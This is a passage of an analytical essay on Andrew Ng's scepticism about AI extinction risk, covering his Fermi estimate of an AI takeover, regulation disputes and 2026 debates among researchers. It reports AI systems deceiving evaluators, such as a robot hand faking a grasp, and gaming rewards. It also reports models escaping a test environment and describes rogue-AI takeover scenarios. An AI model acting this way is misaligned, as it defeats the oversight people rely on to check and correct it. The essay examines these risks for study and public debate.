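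Human judgment remains the weak point. In one of OpenAI's 2017 tests, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers noticed this and added lines to the picture to help people judge depth. Noticing and fixing such errors is much harder with the models of 2026. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two clips, but nobody can check a program in seconds if it would take an expert three hours to write. If a bad answer looks good, people will prefer it, and training will encourage more like it. Automatic tests don't need a human judge, but a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. These two problems, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were both on the 2016 list, and nobody has a general solution to either.

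This record counts against Ng's claim that productive work was impossible. Useful research began almost at once, some of it by a former colleague of his and some of it based on a paper Ng had co-written. But most of the progress came from studying faults in existing machines, as Ng might have expected. The cooperative game, which was meant for more capable robots, has influenced how researchers think more than how companies train chatbots. It is also unclear how much safer the early work has made the world, because learning from human preferences also made chatbots far more useful, which encouraged companies to build more powerful ones.

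### Killer robots and jobs

Ng also wanted people to talk less about killer robots because, as he said in early 2015, the subject was a "distraction" from the effect of AI on jobs. He feared that machines would displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers, Splinter reported. Two years later he accused people of using hype about evil AI to "whitewash" job losses, and said that Silicon Valley needed to own up to them. He wanted the government to pay unemployed people to study skills that employers needed.

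In January 2020, the Slate Star Codex *Book Review* observed that automation seemed as if it should be destroying jobs, but that the evidence still suggested it was not. More recently, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and job losses were not among the five most common choices. The survey did not measure how many people have lost work to AI.

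A separate question is whether fear of extinction draws attention away from job losses. The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. Those harms, including job losses, remained people's main worry.

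One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such effect.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that messages about extinction from AI had not produced sustained public action, and that concern rose when people heard about nearer harms such as lost jobs. Killer robots therefore seem unlikely to draw much public attention away from those nearer harms.

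But Ng's complaint also concerned governments and technology companies, and experiments on newspaper readers cannot show how officials spend their time or money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open its effects on funding and regulation.

Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians had done and found the distraction argument largely unsupported. President Biden's executive order on AI covered job displacement as well as bias and fraud. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. These are a few selected examples, and co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Swoboda and colleagues also accepted that some trade-offs exist. Removing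 biased material from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a takeover by AI.

None of these studies measured attention in 2015, when Ng first complained. But the open letter from January of that year called for research on both jobs and superintelligence, so at least some people worried about one also wanted work on the other.

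## How Ng has restated the position since 2023

In 2015 Ng conceded that AI might turn evil in some distant century. By 2023 he was saying that he could see no way for it to cause human extinction. He had said something similar on Quora, but it was now his main argument, and he no longer relied on the danger being centuries away.

Ng was prompted to restate his position by the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The signatories wanted reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning whom Ng respected.

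Ng replied the following week in *Existential Risk?* (2023), published in The Batch, the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". The alarm reminded him of the warnings from Musk, Gates and Hawking, but he admitted that this time prominent scientists shared it. He felt obliged to keep an open mind, so he promised to talk to people who took the risk seriously and report what he learned.

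Hinton was one of them. In a conversation that Ng published that June, the two agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks of AI, as climate scientists had on the risks of climate change.

Ng gave his conclusion that October in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023). People had told him that somebody might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI might inadvertently drive humanity extinct, as humans have done to other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He said he could not prove them wrong, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth would not lead aliens to come and wipe us out.

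The second scenario is close to Bostrom's, so Ng was now answering the argument he had mostly missed in 2015. His request for details was fair, but anyone could give only limited detail. A beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves will beat them. The comparison with aliens has the same weakness as the one with Mars, since nobody is spending billions of dollars on attracting aliens.

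### The one-in-ten-million estimate

On 6 December 2023 the US Senate held a forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios", for which Ng and Russell both wrote statements. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he repeated that he saw no "plausible path" to extinction, but he also tried to put a number on the risk. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he argued that people overestimate disasters they can easily picture, so averaging experts' opinions was a poor way to measure the danger. He preferred a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that splits a question into steps, guesses a number for each and multiplies them. His example covered an AI takeover in the next 100 years:

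- **A leading AI system goes rogue.** It picks a goal, deliberately or by accident, that involves wiping out humanity. Asked to cut carbon emissions, for instance, it decides to get rid of people. Ng put this below 1 in 1,000.
- **Other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it.** He put this below 1 in 100.
- **The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone,** perhaps by getting hold of nuclear weapons or manipulating people into using them. He put this below 1 in 100 too.

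Multiplying these gives a chance of 1 in 10 million per century. Ng wrote that at that rate, we should expect AI to cause human extinction about once in a billion years.

Ng called the calculation "hypothetical" and said he had made "debatable assumptions". *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) gave the figure as Ng's odds without either caveat. But Ng also wrote that he believed the risk was "vanishingly small" regardless, so the number does not misrepresent his general view.

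The result depends heavily on the guesses:

| Assumptions | Goes rogue | Others fail to stop it | Gains the means | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Each ten times higher | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Much more pessimistic | 10% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 200 |

The last row gives 0.5%, which is 50,000 times Ng's answer. Nobody has a record of past cases that would show which row is closest.

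Multiplying the probabilities is also correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. An AI that can evade every other system is much more likely to gain the means to kill people, because both take skill at planning, hacking and deception. Suppose that 1 in 100 rogue systems is brilliant and has a 90% chance at each of the last two steps, while the rest have a 0.1% chance. The average chance at each step is still about 1%, as in Ng's estimate. But the chance of passing both is about 0.8% instead of 0.01%, because the brilliant systems account for nearly all of it. The total risk rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 120,000.

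Very small estimates are also fragile because the whole line of reasoning might be mistaken. Someone who was 99% sure of Ng's figure, but gave a 1% chance that the real risk was 10%, should put the overall risk at about 0.1%, which is 10,000 times Ng's figure.

Ng's evidence for the first step came from the systems of 2023, which he said were already smart enough to know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. But his estimate covers every leading system that anyone builds in the next hundred years. If there were 1,000 of them, each could have only about a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue. The second step assumes that the other leading systems would be on our side. Companies train their models in similar ways, so a fault that made one dangerous might affect others.

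The estimate also excludes a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, because it counts only human extinction. And it covers only one route to disaster, although the risks from separate routes would add up. The number of routes is disputed. Nuño, a sceptic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how "conjunctive" AI doom is, meaning how far it requires several things to go wrong together, but acknowledged that people who fear it see many separate ways it could happen.

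In his statement to the same forum, Russell said an AI could do harm without a body or built-in weapons, because AI systems could already send email, hire people, and buy goods and services online, including DNA synthesis. He did not estimate how likely such harm was. He argued that developers did not understand their systems well enough to control more capable ones, and he again made the case for preparing early.

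Since 2023, the evidence on Ng's first step has become less reassuring. According to Fortune (2026), two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment before the staff letter of July 2026. Escaping a test is much less serious than choosing a goal that would wipe out humanity, but it suggests that a model can know what people want and still not do it.

METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of these risks in October 2026. It agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low that July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. METR thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. In terms of Ng's estimate, most of the protection came from the last step, and it will weaken as models improve.

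In his statement, Ng also said he thought bioweapons would remain hard to make even with AI. He wrote that ChatGPT can explain how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very difficult. Russell pointed to a study with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed how easily people could get detailed advice on new pathogens from language models. The study was about access to knowledge, whereas Ng's point was mainly about laboratory work. Ng also expected a warning, because drug companies would probably learn to create cures quickly and cheaply before terrorists could create diseases.

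Ng wanted Congress to pay government agencies to make such estimates properly, by listing realistic scenarios and working out the probability of each. He expected this to weed out unrealistic worries. Still, he was now recommending a way to work on dangerous AI, after saying in 2015 that he did not know how to do so productively.

### Who gains from the fear

Ng has also tried to explain why so many well-informed people disagree with him. He told the Senate that some were sincere, but that large companies had a reason to exaggerate the danger. Governments might respond with licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind those companies, making it harder for others to compete, especially with open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Non-profits could raise money to fight "phantoms", and individuals could earn speaking fees.

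In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024), he added that entrepreneurs could impress investors by calling their technology dangerous, since anything able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". He also said he had seen people get attention for mild warnings, make stronger ones, and then feel they had to stay consistent with their earlier statements.

These incentives are real, but companies have often acted against them when governments proposed rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Ng opposed it because it regulated people who train models instead of people who misuse them, and he accused one prominent backer of having a financial conflict of interest. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, which suggests they did not want rules like these to keep out competitors.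 Anthropic was more favourable after amendments. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

They did so again in July 2026, when Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that it was trying to protect its closed models from competition and said he had "never advocated" a ban. But Quartz (2026) reported that he supported mandatory safety testing for all capable models, open or closed. A large company can afford such tests more easily than a small one, so Ng's worry about competition still applies even if Amodei is sincere.

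Talking about danger can also cost a company money by prompting government restrictions. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of security concerns, and Anthropic suspended access for all users the next day. The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Ng thought the controls were inappropriate but argued that companies which use fear as marketing make them more likely.

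Many people who warn about AI risk do not work for AI companies, and some are attacking those companies. The day before Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement on the risks the company was taking. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. Ng could reply that the statement helps a non-profit raise money, but if everyone who might speak has a motive, motives cannot show which warnings are false. Ng has a financial interest too, since he sells AI courses and runs a fund that invests in AI companies.

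He has partly conceded the point. In the 2024 letter, he wrote that anyone's motives are "ultimately" hard to guess and that arguments about substance matter most. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he said that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He was angry instead at organisations that test which messages turn the public against AI. He noted that one such study had found that talk of extinction mostly failed to do this. If so, such talk is a poor way to frighten the public, though it might still work on legislators or investors.

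The same letter shows how his view of job losses had changed since 2015. He still called them a real problem, but now thought that fear of them was overblown too, partly because companies that had overhired during the pandemic were blaming AI for layoffs.

### Motors and models

Ng's main proposal to the Senate was to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. He compared an AI model to an electric motor. A car might need a motor of perhaps 100 horsepower and a blender only two, but somebody could use either motor in a dangerous medical device or in a laboratory making a bioweapon. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons, not motors. He likewise thought it misguided to judge an AI model's danger by the amount of computation used to train it, as a recent White House order had done.

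Ng supported some regulation. He wanted stricter rules for applications that could cause deaths, and for those that reach many people, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100. He also wanted to extend a proposed transparency law for social media to any company that delivers content to a large audience.

The motor comparison works well for a system that does one job, such as Baidu's speech recogniser, but less well for a general model, because training can give the model abilities that its developers did not plan. A bigger motor only turns things with more force, but a more capable model may break into computer systems that a weaker one could not. Russell wanted developers to prove before release that their models would not copy themselves or break into other computers. Both behaviours are properties of the model, whatever application somebody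 later builds with it. Russell noted that governments already require proof of safety for nuclear power, aircraft and medicines.

Russell's approach has drawbacks that Ng would point to. It would require every copy of an open-source model to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down, which would be hard to reconcile with how open-source development now works. Russell also did not explain how anyone could prove such things about a system whose workings nobody understands. He included open models because bad actors can get them for free and easily remove their safeguards.

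Under Ng's definition, a model that is still in a company's data centre, with no outside users, is only "a piece of math". The reported escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment is a problem for that view, because the models could have done harm before anyone built an application with them. Rules that become stricter as an application gains users would not cover such a case. The European Union's AI Act also regulates models, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that companies may not have to report some similar incidents.

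Ng accepted some regulation of models in June 2026. Anthropic's Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding security flaws in software, and the White House responded with an order on the most advanced models. The order increased cyber defence efforts and set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with the government. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), Ng called the order "a close call" but "a reasonable compromise".

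This was consistent with his argument to the Senate that finding flaws more easily helps defenders in the long run, but that a hostile state with advanced AI might attack a regional bank that lacked it. In 2026 he described such an attack as a "legitimate risk" during the transition, while still calling extinction a science-fiction story that lobbyists used to get burdensome rules. He compared overregulation to the rules in many American states that require hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for money.

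Legislators continued to propose much stricter rules for developers. In November, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That spring, Ng had backed a White House plan to override state laws that limited AI development.

### The dispute of September 2026

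Ng was calm partly because he had a modest view of what AI could do. In late 2025 he called the technology "limited" and did not expect it to replace people soon, according to NBC News Clone's *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans*. That November, when an 18-year-old feared there would be no meaningful work left after university, Ng reassured them that people would have plenty to do for decades.

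In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, responded that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but that the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Fortune reported that he also said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

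Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, also supported the warning. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit.

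A week later Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the AI boom to win publicity and influence regulation, and was doing it again. Constantin, who reported the interview, disputed that there was a campaign. She noted that Coxon's post had reached 150 million views, but said her own publication had found people imitating one another rather than coordinating. She also pointed out that the EU's AI Act already covers both the practical risks Ng wanted to prioritise and the loss of control he dismissed.

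Within days, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further than Ng. He said there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday and that the people predicting one "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, who would buy fewer of them in a slowdown.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, also rejected the forecast of extinction, but he did not think Coxon was part of a publicity effort. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he defended Coxon against false claims about his career and said the post had helped reveal what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking. Marcus's view of Coxon fits the evidence better than Ng's account. Hubinger and Christiano may be wrong, but a company is unlikely to promote itself by having an alignment lead say it has no plan.

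Hubinger's estimate is at least a million times higher than the result of Ng's calculation, and covers a period one-tenth as long. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI, according to Fortune (2026). The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Ng was right to distrust averages of experts' opinions, but his own three numbers were also opinions, as was Hubinger's estimate.
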